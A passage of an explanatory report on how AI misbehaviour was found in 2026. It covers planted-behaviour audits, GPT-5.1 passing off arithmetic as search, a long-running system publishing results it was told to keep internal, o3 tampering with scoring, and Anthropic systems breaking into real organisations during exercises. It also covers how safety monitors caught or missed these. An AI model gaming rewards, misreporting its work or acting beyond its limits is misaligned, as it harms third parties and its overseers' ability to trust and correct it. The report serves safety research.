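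Kane and colleagues first tried this on five systems that misbehaved only when their instructions indicated that nobody would review their replies. They could not tell these systems from harmless counterparts using ten standard attacks, but they could tell all five pairs apart by training 5% of the numbers. They then compared each system's response to five different behaviours, without using the harmless counterparts. This identified the right behaviour in four cases but failed for laziness, which all five systems were slow to learn.

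Another test used a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight system, sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the numbers trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. A large earlier search had likewise found prompts that triggered the false claims but none that triggered the other two behaviours.

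The method could in principle have helped with the system that gave bomb-making instructions in Morse code, because an auditor could have tested for the instructions without thinking of Morse code. But somebody still has to name the behaviour to test for. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain.

### What people noticed in use

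In calculator hacking, GPT-5.1 did arithmetic in its browser and presented it as a search. This is a rare example of a new kind of misbehaviour in a widely used system. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) classifies it as reward hacking. The likely cause is that training rewarded the model for appearing to search and did not check what it was doing.

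Williams and colleagues found only in hindsight that their audit "would have surfaced" the behaviour before release. The behaviour was also an easy case, because it was the most common misaligned behaviour OpenAI measured in any release it studied.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues suspect that the simulation software differed too much from the software that serves real users, a problem they have since addressed. In 300,000 replies, the forecast rate would give about 5 cases and the actual rate about 106. If calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.4, the simulation might therefore have contained too few cases for an auditor to notice.

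Some failures are hard to see until a real user reacts. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. The judges had no list of failures to look for. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for its systems in these conversations as in others.

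In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, and the user complained after running it. A simulation that stops after one reply would contain the code but not the complaint. Sheahan's method depends on users reacting badly, so it may miss harms that users enjoy, such as excessive flattery.

OpenAI found more serious failures when its staff used a system designed to work alone for very long periods. The system had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that earlier systems usually stopped when they met a restriction, while this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. In one case, it published results on a public website despite instructions to share them only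 inside the company.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. A system that works for days has more opportunities to misbehave than one that works for minutes, and a series of acceptable steps can still lead to something its user would never have approved. OpenAI noticed the failures because it had restricted who could use the system and was monitoring it.

OpenAI then paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the system to remember its instructions better during long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews whole sessions and can stop them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the ones they missed were of low severity. The replay was not an independent test, because OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to such failures. Results from new use are better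 evidence, and OpenAI reported no serious evasion in the first few weeks after restoring limited access.

### Surprises during tests for something else

A targeted test can reveal a danger its designers were not testing for. METR was measuring how well OpenAI's o3 could write software and do AI research when it noticed that some scores were impossibly high. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* explains that o3 had tampered with the scoring or found the stored answers. It cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and it eventually cheated in every run on one task from another set.

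METR found the cheating by inspecting unusually high scores and by having another AI system read the transcripts. Both methods raised many false alarms, so people checked the results. On an earlier system, inspecting the scores found three real cases and the AI reader found four, with two cases in common. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate animal populations, and the same calculation can estimate the total number of cheating cases. If the two methods are independent, the estimate is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, of which METR found five. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it would be too low if some cheating is hard for both methods to detect. METR warned that it might have missed a lot.

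Anthropic's incidents in 2026 were much more serious. They occurred in cybersecurity exercises where the system had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The system was told it had no internet access, but an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises and left them connected. In four incidents, systems broke into real organisations' computers.

Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 outside computers installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. An internal research system stopped attacking after identifying its surroundings as real, but it continued in most reruns. OpenAI had a similar incident while two of its systems with reduced refusals were taking an internal test of their cyberattack abilities, according to *Your AIs don't do what you want, this is really bad*.

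Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the systems kept writing that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it blamed recklessness and "biased reasoning", meaning that the systems interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. When Anthropic showed individual pieces of evidence to fresh copies of Mythos 5, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real computer. In reruns of the incident, Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

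Anthropic's audits before release had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had seen milder forms of both problems, so the gap was mainly in the situations it tested. It had never tried an exercise that had no legitimate solution and gave mixed signals about what was real.

The audits may also have been too noisy to help Anthropic make an important choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One had been trained with extra exercises that taught it to respect boundaries. The version without these exercises scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Anthropic released that version because staff found it easier to work with, and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

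Once Anthropic had identified the problem, it could test for it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 33% for the later Mythos 5.1. Anthropic doesn't know how well these rates predict real behaviour, because the auditor was trying to provoke harm and the systems correctly identified the exercise as a simulation. A separate experiment suggests that training can reduce the problem. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, a version of Mythos 5 with more training on boundaries averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

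### Dangers that people predicted and acted on

The main success of targeted testing in 2026 is finding hacking ability. Developers had named hacking as a threat and built tests for it before their systems were very good at it. OpenAI tightened its controls on GPT-6 Astra after such tests, and Anthropic released its systems with programs called classifiers that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

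The incidents are evidence that the tests, in which systems try to break into mock networks, were measuring a real ability. Mythos 5 broke into a real company's database while taking such a test. The tests correctly indicated that these systems could attack computers, but not that they would attack computers other than the intended targets.

The classifiers also flagged behavior that Anthropic had not designed them to catch. Anthropic built them to stop people from misusing its systems, but had switched them off for the exercises because they would have blocked the test. When it ran them on records of the three incidents it had studied in depth, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the system's turns, including many from before the system reached the internet. A single flag is enough to end a session. By contrast, a monitor designed to catch sabotage flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's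 actions, because the system's reasoning led it to judge that nothing was real. The monitor flagged about half when the reasoning was removed.

This supports the hope that a safeguard against one threat will work against others, but it doesn't show how many attacks the safeguards have prevented.

### Weighing the record

| Finding | How it came to light | What people had named beforehand |
|---|---|---|
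| Cheating by o3 | METR followed up odd results in capability tests | Reward hacking in general |
| Calculator hacking | It appeared in GPT-5.1, and a simulation detected it in hindsight | Dishonesty in general |
| OpenAI's long-running system evading restrictions | Staff used the system under monitoring | Misbehaviour in shorter tasks |
| Attacks on real organisations | Anthropic searched old test transcripts | Milder recklessness and biased reasoning |
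| Advanced hacking ability | Developers and governments tested for it | The ability itself |

No open-ended search before release found any of these. Such searches have found other behaviours, including attempts by systems to expose wrongdoing and a tendency of Claude 4 systems to drift into what Anthropic called "spiritual bliss". These were strange and sometimes worrying, but less serious than the attacks on real organisations.

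Calculator hacking is the failure that most plausibly needed an open-ended search, because hardly anyone would have written a test for a system using a browser as a calculator, but a broad test of honesty about tools might have caught it. A targeted test could have found the failures in long tasks and in the cybersecurity exercises without a new concept of misbehaviour, if somebody had thought to make it long enough or to give the system an impossible task. An open-ended search limited to short conversations would have missed them too.

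The published record is also a biased sample. Physicists routinely publish searches that find nothing, but an AI company can decide whether to describe a failure that only its own staff saw. A company that doesn't disclose its failures may therefore look safer than one that does. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for describing its failures in detail.

Surprises also make better stories than precautions that worked, so targeted testing probably looks less useful than it is. The record omits failures that nobody has noticed, so it understates how much both kinds of search have missed.

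Tests with planted behaviours have their own bias, because researchers choose which cases to report. Kane and colleagues tried their method on seven AuditBench systems that showed their planted behaviour clearly, so the results may not hold for subtler behaviours. They had preregistered their selection rule, which at least prevented them from picking the systems on which the method worked.

Outside investigators can correct some of these biases if they see the original transcripts. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate its incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. It initially lasts eight weeks.
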